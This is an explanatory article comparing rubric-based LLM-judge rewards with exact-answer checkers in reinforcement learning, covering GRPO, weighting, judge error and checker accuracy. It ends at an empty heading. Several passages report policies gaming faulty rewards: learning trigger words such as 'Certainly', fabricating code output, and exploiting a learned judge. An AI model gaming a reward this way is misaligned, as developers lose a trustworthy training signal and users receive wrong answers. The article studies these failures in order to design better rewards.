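# How closely rubric-based rewards approximate verifiable rewards

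## How exact-answer rewards and rubric rewards work

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, a short program can score each attempt by comparing final answers. No such program exists for a parent's question about a feverish child, so developers increasingly have a second language model grade answers to such questions against a written checklist, called a rubric. Many tasks allow both methods, because people can also write rubrics for problems that a program can score. On those tasks, we can measure how much the results of the two methods differ. The difference matters most for tasks that allow only a rubric, because they have no exact score to check the grade against.

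### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy samples several responses to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The reward function gives each response a number. The training procedure uses these numbers to compute advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response is than the policy's usual response to that prompt. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens (word fragments) of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable. The next step uses the updated policy and new prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, according to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

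DeepSeek's algorithm, which most work on rubric rewards has also adopted, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. If the policy has written G responses to a prompt and they have earned the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

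A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

and every token of the response receives that same advantage. Two brakes act on the update. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its previous value in one go, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two right responses each have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones each have −0.58. If all eight had been right or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

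Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the exact update for rewards of 0 and 1. With k correct responses out of G, the update points from the wrong responses towards the right ones, and its size scales with the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. An even split therefore gives the largest update, and a unanimous group gives none. Unanimous groups are common. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) samples more prompts than it needs and discards the unanimous groups.

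The policy learns only from score differences within a group, so a good substitute for a programmatic check has to get the order and relative spacing of the responses' scores right. A grader that adds 0.2 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged, as does one that halves every score.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so a small gap in scores can become a large gap in advantages. If eight responses are split evenly between scores of 0.70 and 0.72, their advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be if the scores were 0 and 1. A checking program that returns only 0 or 1 never produces a gap of 0.02, but a graded score can, perhaps because of one doubtful verdict on a minor point. GRPO then gives that gap the same weight as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so it doesn't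 enlarge small gaps this way.

### Rewards that a program computes

A verifiable reward is a reward computed by a program, called the checker. The simplest kind is the exact-answer reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as 1 if the policy's output is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise, and uses it directly to compute the GRPO advantage.

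A checker has to decide whether the policy's answer is equivalent to the known one. A checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" if the known answer is "1/2". A symbolic checker accepts either form because it parses both as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal. Both kinds first have to find the final answer inside a long response, so developers tell the policy to put it in a fixed place; DeepSeek asked for it in a box. Code has no single correct text to compare with, so the checker runs the program against test cases. For structured output such as a data file, Bay and Yearick also list a parser or a schema as a possible checker.

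The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) uses the term "rule-based rewards" and notes that other work calls them verifiable rewards. Rule-based rewards also include format rewards, which don't depend on whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek, for example, added a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags and gave it the same weight as the accuracy reward.

Unless a test is faulty, a checker returns the same verdict on the same response every time, without relying on a second model's opinion. It scores only what it compares, so an exact-answer checker gives full marks to a muddled derivation that reaches the right number. It also needs a known answer.

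### Rewards from a rubric

The term "rubric" comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, written in natural language and divided into units that an evaluator can verify one at a time. Some rubrics grade a few broad dimensions, such as clarity, on a scale. Others use only criteria that a response either meets or doesn't, and this yes-or-no kind is the most common in training.

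Experts can write the criteria. For HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. That is expensive, and most training work has a language model write the rubric instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini a question and a reference answer (a known good answer) and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to make sense on its own and carry a label: Essential, Important, Optional, or Pitfall (a common mistake). For about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, the models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question, close to the minimum allowed.

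One science question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The reference answer is a single sentence in favour of ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria. The two Essential criteria are that the response names ethanol and that it explains the choice by the polarity of the solvents. The three Important criteria cover the role of solubility constants, the effect of emulsifiers, and the chemical properties of the substances. An Optional criterion rewards extra detail, and a Pitfall criterion covers the mistake of treating boric acid as an ionic compound. An exact-answer checker would check only whether the response names ethanol.

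The judge, the language model that applies the rubric, reads the prompt, the response and a criterion j, then answers yes or no, which gives a verdict c_j of 1 or 0. Some systems use a graded score instead. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a score equal to the logarithm of the judge's probability of answering "Yes" minus the logarithm of its probability of answering "No". The score is positive when "Yes" is more probable, and it rises as "Yes" becomes more probable relative to "No". It can also be converted into a probability.

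Yes-or-no verdicts give GRPO many tied rewards, since seven equally weighted criteria allow only eight different totals. Log-probability scores break the ties but introduce a distortion that Fan and colleagues call reward gain imbalance. The gap between a judge's scores for responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't is wide for some criteria and narrow for others, and a criterion's effective weight is its written weight multiplied by that gap. With the small open model Mistral-7B as judge, the gap averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal written weights had very unequal effects on the reward.

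### Combining the verdicts

GRPO needs one number per response. The usual way to get it is a weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j. They set the weights by label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, with pitfalls phrased so that avoiding the mistake earns the credit. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 whatever the length of the rubric. (Under GRPO the division makes no difference to the advantages, since it is the same for every response to a prompt.)

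The boric acid rubric can rank responses differently from an exact-answer check. Its weights add up to 5.3. A response consisting only of the reference answer's one correct sentence satisfies the first criterion and avoids the pitfall, which earns 1.9 out of 5.3, or 0.36. A response that wrongly names benzene but fully satisfies the judge on polarity, solubility constants and emulsifiers loses only the first criterion and earns 0.81. An exact-answer checker would give these two responses 1 and 0, so if they were the only two in the group, the two rewards would push the policy in opposite directions. This example is contrived, and how often real responses form such pairs would have to be measured.

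When criterion scores are summed, points for easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. If a rubric has negative weights for bad behaviour, that paper's formula divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights only and clips the result to between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses compensation with a gate that sets the whole reward to zero when a response fails any essential criterion. In the boric acid case, the gate would rightly zero the answer that names benzene, but it would also zero the bare correct sentence, which lacks the essential explanation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a flat sum also ignores dependencies among criteria, as when one criterion only makes sense if another holds.

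Another drawback of rubric rewards is that the number of requests to the judge grows with the number of criteria, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, so judging each response on 7.5 criteria takes 120 verdicts per prompt.

Their alternative, implicit aggregation, uses one request per response. The judge receives the prompt, the response and all the criteria with their labels, and returns a single overall rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. This removes the need to choose numerical weights, but the rating doesn't show which criterion lowered the score. Whether the answer that names benzene gets a 2 or an 8 depends on how the judge weighs one fatal error against six satisfied criteria.

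### Other rewards that come from a model

A judge can also rate a response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on such ratings, using a judge prompt that closely resembles the one for implicit aggregation but omits the criteria. In another version, the judge sees the reference answer and rates the response against it, again without criteria. Without a rubric, the judge model applies its own standard of quality, which may shift from one prompt to the next.

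A preference-trained reward model is a separate network that has learned to score responses from examples of better and worse ones. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one built to reward helpfulness. An existing model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of responses to a query four times, in random order to offset any bias towards the first response. The developers averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. They trained the reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs. Such a model outputs a score without giving reasons. To change its standard, developers have to collect new comparisons and retrain it, whereas they can change a rubric by editing a sentence.

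DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies exploit the reward models' weaknesses in large-scale training. For general tasks, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage.

By early 2025, verifiable rewards had worked well in mathematics and coding but were of little use elsewhere, and open-ended tasks usually relied on a preference model. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of the field, lists the complaints that such models need many comparisons, reduce several kinds of quality to one label, and overfit to surface features like length and formatting. Evaluators had already moved from general instructions for judges to checklists written for each prompt, and HealthBench supplied a large set of them that year. Safety researchers had an older precedent in methods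 such as Constitutional AI, in which a model applies a written list of principles to another model's output. Using the checklist score as a reward required little further change, and several groups did so within months of each other. It helped that the new method could be presented as an extension of one that already worked, since the weighted sum includes the exact-answer reward as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

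## Four senses in which a rubric reward can match a verifiable one

Developers train on rubrics with seven or more criteria. Whether such a rubric comes close to the exact-answer reward depends on which of at least four meanings of "close" is used. In the definitions below, v is the checker's verdict on a response (1 or 0) and r is its rubric reward.

1. Verdict agreement: on a fixed set of responses, there is a cut-off such that r reaches it exactly when v = 1. Studies usually report a weaker quantity, the share of responses on which the two verdicts match.
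2. Order agreement: whenever one response to a prompt is right and another is wrong according to the checker, the right one has the higher r.
3. Equal training results: two copies of one policy, trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one with each reward, reach the same accuracy on new problems.
4. Lasting agreement: verdict or order agreement, measured again and again on the policy's current responses, stays as high during training as it was at the start.

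Lasting agreement is the hardest to measure, because someone has to keep grading new responses by a better standard than the training reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol for tasks without a checker. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers a separate set of prompts, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. The protocol tracks the gap between their scores, as well as the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Both measurements are estimates of lasting agreement, since the stronger judge can also be wrong.

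### Why none of them guarantees the next

A grader that always agreed with the checker's verdicts would score every right response above every wrong one, but a grader that agrees most of the time may not separate them at all within a prompt. Suppose the policy gets 90% of its attempts right on half the prompts, which are easy, and 10% right on the other half, which are hard. A grader that passes every response to an easy prompt and fails every response to a hard one matches the checker 90% of the time. Yet it gives the same score to every response in a prompt's group, so the policy learns nothing. Real rubrics also produce tied groups. At one training checkpoint in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups.

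Order agreement does not determine the spacing of the scores. For example, a rubric might give two right responses 1.00 and 0.50, and two wrong responses in the same group 0.45 and 0.40. The order is correct, but the mean is 0.59, so the advantages are +1.71, −0.36, −0.57 and −0.78, and training makes the second right response less likely. The exact-answer reward would have given both right responses an advantage of +1.

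The spacing between rewards also affects how fast the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward with little variance across the policy's responses slows learning, however accurately it ranks them, so a more accurate reward model can be worse to train on. The proof covers plain policy-gradient training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which should offset part of the effect.

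Experiments show the same gap between ranking well and training well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. It also cites a case in which random rewards, which have no agreement with correct rewards, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. One disputed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model,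 so similar accuracy after training is weak evidence that two rewards agree.

Equal training results also don't imply lasting agreement. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers, such as one that accepted any response containing a certain word. Some policies stalled below the accuracy they would have reached with a sound checker, but mostly caught up when the researchers used the sound checker for one step in every ten. Even then, in most cases the faulty checker ended up accepting every response, right or wrong, because the policies had learned to combine whatever triggered acceptance with correct reasoning. The result of a comparison also depends on when in training it is made. In one run that Gupta and Joshi list, the reward from a trained judge diverged from true accuracy only near step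 450, so a test at step 400 would have missed the problem.

### A rubric of one criterion and a rubric of seven

Gunjal and colleagues note that the exact-answer reward is a rubric with a single criterion, matching the known answer, which has a weight of 1.

A verifiable reward can be written as a rubric with one criterion, that the answer matches the reference, if a program computes the match. This shows only that one particular rubric behaves like a checker. Other rubrics may not be close to it, just as a seventh-degree polynomial need not be nearly straight because straight lines are a special case of polynomials. If a judge decides the match instead of a program, even the one-criterion rubric can depart from the checker.

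A medical example from the same paper shows how far a longer rubric can depart from a verifiable reward. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is a cautious partial correction of about 150 mEq. The rubric has the same mix of labels as the one for boric acid, so its training weights also add up to 5.3. The table applies these weights to three responses. The responses and the arithmetic are illustrations, not results from the paper.

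| Criterion | Weight | "About 150 mEq" and nothing else | Full explanation, wrong partial dose | All 780 mEq, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Justifies a partial correction | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
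| Avoids the overcorrection pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward (total / 5.3) | | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

An exact-answer check on the dose would score the three responses 1, 0 and 0. As with boric acid, the two rewards give opposite advantages in a group made up of the bare correct answer and the well-explained wrong one. The exact-answer check gives +1 and −1, and the rubric gives −1 and +1. The rubric scores even the response that recommends five times the reference dose above the bare correct one.

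The pitfall criterion is ambiguous, but the result holds under either reading. The weights presuppose positively phrased pitfalls, whereas this one begins "Does not mention the risks". If the judge requires a mention of the risks, the bare correct dose falls to 0.19. If the judge takes the words literally and rewards silence about them, the explained wrong dose falls to 0.64 and the 780 mEq response rises to 0.68, but both still outrank the correct dose.

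The rubric ranks a correct dose with an explanation above one without, which is defensible because a bare number is a poor reply to a clinical question. But that doesn't justify ranking a wrong dose above a correct one. How often this reversal occurs depends on how much the responses in a group differ in their explanations. If they all explain the case equally well, only the dose criterion separates them, and the rubric ranks them as the checker would.

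### When the correct answer always decides the order

A large enough weight on the answer rules out the reversal. Let the answer criterion have weight w and the other criteria a combined weight W. A right response scores at least w and a wrong one at most W, so every possible right response outscores every possible wrong one exactly when w > W. Right responses then score above half of the total and wrong ones below it, so the condition also guarantees verdict agreement, provided that the judge makes no mistakes. In the bicarbonate rubric, the dose criterion would need a weight above 4.3 instead of 1.0. The spacing problem would remain, since a response that gives only the correct dose could still score below its group's mean.

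Gating by correctness goes further, because it withholds all other credit from a wrong response. *H²R* (2026), a method for mathematics, gives a wrong solution 0 and a right one

0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4)

where p counts points for the reasoning process. Right solutions score between 0.6 and 1. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, this gate led to an accuracy of 45.65%, a softer gate to 41.30% and no gate to 39.13%. Among wrong responses, the share that collected at least three process points was 0.0% with the gate, 18.7% with the softer one and 34.2% without. The accuracy figures deserve some caution. All three are multiples of 1/46, so if the test had 46 problems, the gaps would amount to two and three problems.

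*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports a similar failure with an ungated sum. The policy kept collecting points for the behavioural components while its accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the weights would only move the loophole, and it too recommends a gate. By the condition above, giving correctness more than half the total weight would at least keep wrong answers below right ones, but on problems it cannot solve, the policy could still raise its reward by earning more behavioural points. A gate removes that incentive, but it needs a trustworthy verdict on the answer, and where no checker exists, that verdict has to come from the judge.

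### Random error in the judge's verdict

Suppose that a rubric has only the answer criterion and that the judge sometimes errs. It accepts a wrong answer with probability a (false credit) and rejects a right one with probability b (missed credit). A right response then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the expected gap between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

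GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share h of the responses is right, the judge accepts a share q = h(1 − b) + (1 − h)a, and for large groups the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The expected gap in advantages is therefore J/√(q(1 − q)). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula.

Suppose the judge accepts 20% of wrong responses (a = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (b = 0.1), and half of all responses are right (h = 0.5). A perfect judge would produce a gap of 1/0.5 = 2. The fallible judge accepts 55% of the responses, so the standard deviation of its rewards is 0.497 and the gap is 0.7/0.497, or about 1.41. The gap is about 30% smaller, but right responses still score higher on average. If the judge's errors are independent, it orders a pair of one right and one wrong response correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%,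 ties them with probability 26% and reverses them with probability 2%.

The same judge does more damage on hard prompts. If only 5% of responses are right, the gap is 4.59 with a perfect judge but 1.65 with the fallible one, because four out of five responses it accepts are wrong. The two kinds of error are also no longer equivalent. With J fixed at 0.7, the gap is 3.81 if all errors are missed credit and 1.48 if all are false credit. Rad and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained a policy on Python tasks and flipped test results at random, with J at 0.3. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy scored 16.0 when missed credit dominated and 14.6 when false credit did, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

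Rad and colleagues predict that the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero during training if J is above 0, drifts if J is 0, and grows if J is below 0. Noise that leaves J above 0 would therefore change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Their experiments with the small model Qwen-2.5-3B reproduced the change of direction at J = 0.

The claim about the endpoint holds less well. It assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the original policy. If training is limited or drift is penalized, random errors can lower the final accuracy too. The effect of noise also varies between models. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts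 only slower learning.

Someone who knows a and b can correct the reward by subtracting a from the judge's verdict and dividing by 1 − a − b. The result equals the true verdict on average. GRPO's normalization cancels this correction if it is applied beforehand, so published corrections act after the normalization. One, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), estimates the missed-credit rate by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that with real checkers it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule.

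In a longer rubric, judge errors also raise the weight the answer needs. If the judge errs only on the answer, the expected score difference between the worst right response and the best wrong one is w(1 − a − b) − W. For the bicarbonate rubric and the error rates above, w would have to exceed 4.3/0.7, or about 6.1, for every response with the correct dose to score higher on average than any response with a wrong one.

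### Systematic error

These calculations treat errors as random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error also depends on some other feature of the response, such as its format, length or use of a particular phrase. The policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but it can't influence random errors.

Suppose the judge's average score is a + J·v + d·f, where f is 1 if the response has the feature and d is the extra credit for it. Training then pushes the policy towards both right answers and the feature. If d is larger than J, a wrong response with the feature outscores a right one without it. Even a small d rewards the policy for adding the feature to every response. If the feature alone is enough for the judge to accept a response, the false-credit rate rises towards 1 as the feature spreads, J falls to 0, and the policy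 has nothing left to learn from. Error rates measured before training therefore apply only to the first steps of training.

The bicarbonate rubric contains such a term even with a perfect judge, because its criteria give credit for explanations. The exact-answer reward gives no such credit, and wrong responses can include explanations too.

Egashira and colleagues tested the distinction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers with known answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning without much effect on the final accuracy. A checker that accepted any answer within a certain relative distance of the true one was accepting nearly everything by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below that of a clean run. When the checker accepted any response containing a trigger word, the outcome depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with a clean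 checker, 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then reasoned mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote Python-like code and made up the output.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, computed with the true checker, of the responses that contain the trigger. Frequent triggers tended to cause collapse when this value was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared before they did harm.

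The near-miss results show that selecting the judge with the lower initial error rate can lead to worse training results. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer wrongly accepted fewer responses at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. But final accuracy was lower with the one-sided checker, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

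Systematic missed credit did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo policy inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. All these faults were artificial, and Egashira and colleagues leave rubric rewards for later work. Measurements of real judges' errors during rubric training also show false credit growing under a weak judge.

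### Whether averaging over criteria removes the error

A rubric might have an advantage over a single verdict here, since errors on different criteria could cancel. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive a bound for this effect. They consider two responses, one of which is truly better, and treat each criterion as a vote of +1 or −1. Criterion k has an edge μ_k, its average vote in the right direction, and the rest of its vote is noise. With weights w_k and V for the variance of the weighted noise, the probability that the rubric prefers the worse response is at most

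exp(−(Σ w_k μ_k)² / 2V)

The derivation assumes that every criterion is informative (μ_k > 0) and that the noise is bounded and not too strongly correlated between criteria. If m criteria have equal weights, the same edge μ, the same noise variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two, the bound becomes

exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Suppose that each criterion picks the better response 70% of the time, so μ = 0.4, and round σ² up to 1. With uncorrelated noise, the bound is 0.57 for 7 criteria and 0.20 for 20. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.79 for 20 criteria and never falls below 0.77, however many are added. The bound is loose (seven independent criteria of this quality would produce a wrong majority only 13% of the time), but it shows that the benefit of adding criteria levels off when they are correlated. This happens because m correlated criteria count as m/[1 + (m −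 1)ρ] independent ones, which never exceeds 3.3 at ρ = 0.3.

Both assumptions can fail. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It chose the better response in 55.6% of the pairs without a rubric, but in only 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone. Random choice would score about 50%, so the combined criteria favoured the worse response more often than the better one, unless many pairs tied and were counted as errors. In either case, many of the criteria can't have been informative.

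Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges carry about two effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 by the formula above. Verdicts on different criteria may be less correlated than verdicts from different judges on the same question. But a single judge usually applies the whole rubric, so its blind spots can affect every verdict.

Shen and colleagues try to build rubrics that satisfy the assumptions. Their method splits any criterion that more than two sample responses satisfy and discards criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It also drops near-duplicates and gives overlapping criteria less weight. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with the correlation-adjusted ones. That difference is only about 12 of 350 pairs, but the gain was similar on a set of 10,200 human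 preferences, from 71.2% to 73.7%.

No choice of positive weights can correct an error that all the criteria share. If a confident tone makes the judge more lenient on every item, every edge may be negative on pairs where the worse response sounds more confident. By the same mathematics, each added criterion then makes the wrong order more certain.

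## How accurate exact-answer checking is

The definitions of agreement above treat the checker's verdict v as correct. If v is sometimes wrong, a rubric that disagrees with the checker may be right, and a rubric that always agrees with it would repeat its errors. An exact-answer checker can reject a correct answer because of how the policy wrote it. It can also give full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, though this is an error only if the reward is supposed to cover the reasoning.

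### Correct answers that checkers reject

Hand-written rules can't anticipate every correct form of an answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of 0.5π for 90° and "180 minutes" for "3 hours". They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the known one. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. They then tested three popular rule-based checkers on the responses of a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on one difficult set. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60% of the correct answers. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from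 stronger models, apparently because those models solve harder problems, whose answers the rules handle badly.

These errors cluster on certain prompts, which makes them worse for GRPO than their average rate suggests. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-examine 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct. This is a share of rejections, so it isn't comparable with the 14% of correct answers that Huang and colleagues' checkers missed. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the policy's answer or the known answer, followed by differences in formatting and then in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

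Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 difficult problems. The checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all responses. Early in training, it found no correct response for 50% of the prompts, but only 35% actually had none. For the other 15%, the model had solved the problem at least once but received zero reward for all eight responses, so it learned nothing from them. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between rule failures on eight responses to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it.

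Exact-answer checkers sometimes reject correct answers because of trivial formatting differences. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, and ran four checkers on the results. Every rejection was therefore an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, gave different results on 49.9% of them. With the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. These percentages do not show how often correct answers are rejected in training, because real responses do not contain these rewrites in equal proportions. Still, two papers that both report an exact-answer reward may have trained on noticeably different rewards.

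One of Xin's checkers also accepts some wrong answers because it allows any number within a relative distance of 0.0001 of the known answer. If the known answer is 10,000, for example, it accepts 10,001. In the tests, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the known answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the known answer was 10,000 or higher. This can't affect results on the AIME, a math competition whose answers lie between 0 and 999, but it would affect results on counting problems with large answers.

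The reference answer can be wrong, in which case the checker rejects correct answers and rewards a wrong one. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 612 multiple-choice medical questions. A language model objected to 136 of the published answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, upheld 125 of the objections. The sample consists mostly of questions on which leading models disagreed or which all twelve tested models missed, so the overall share of wrong published answers must be well below one in five. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left their ranking almost unchanged. Wrong answer keys may therefore barely affect how a benchmark ranks models but still mislead a policy trained on them.

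### What a model-based checker adds

A language model can compare the policy's answer with the known one and recognize equivalent forms that no rule covers. Used alone, it can be less accurate than the rules. On the benchmark MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with 10.4% missed credit and no false credit, and a model-based checker with 16.2% missed credit and 33.6% false credit. Youden's index J is 0.90 for the first and 0.50 for the second. If half of the responses are correct and the errors are random, the formula from the previous section gives an expected gap in advantages of 1.80 for the rule-based checker and 1.02 for the model-based one, compared with 2 for a perfect checker.

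Some model-based checkers err towards rejecting answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Over-accepting checkers are the greater concern for training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the true reward is known exactly, damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with error for over-accepting checkers as for over-rejecting ones.

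Models work better as a second check after the rules. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a small reasoning model re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. On the training set, about 70% of the answers the model accepted were correct, and it accepted half of the correct answers that the rules had rejected. Since the rules had already settled most cases, the whole system's precision stayed above 98%, while the share of correct answers it accepted rose by about 3 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% accuracy on six benchmarks, against 55.0% with the rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer. A fine-tuned model was more accurate on fixed responses, but the run mentioned earlier, which used it as the judge, went wrong near step 450, when the policy learned to exploit it.

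Xu and colleagues' add-on checker works the same way, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that adds 6% to the training time. It raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for one Qwen policy and 2.8 for the other. But Xu and colleagues built one of those benchmarks from problems with hard-to-verify answers, and without it the average gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training problems were also ones on which rule-based checking had produced errors. Better answer checking thus seems to help most on problems whose answers are awkward to write down, and rather little on others.

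### Checkers that test the response itself

Test suites for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a wrong program can pass every test that someone thought to write. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, eightyfold lowered measured pass rates by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. An automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. That figure measures how many tasks someone could cheat on, not how often policies cheat. Tests that language models write can also reject correct programs. In one study, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference patch.

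Checkers can be very accurate when the task allows a complete test. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a policy proposes counterexamples to false mathematical claims, and a program tests whether each object satisfies the assumptions and violates the conclusion. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of these objects and agreed with the program on 173. The program doesn't compare objects with a reference answer, so an unusual but valid object can pass.

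### Right answers from unsound reasoning

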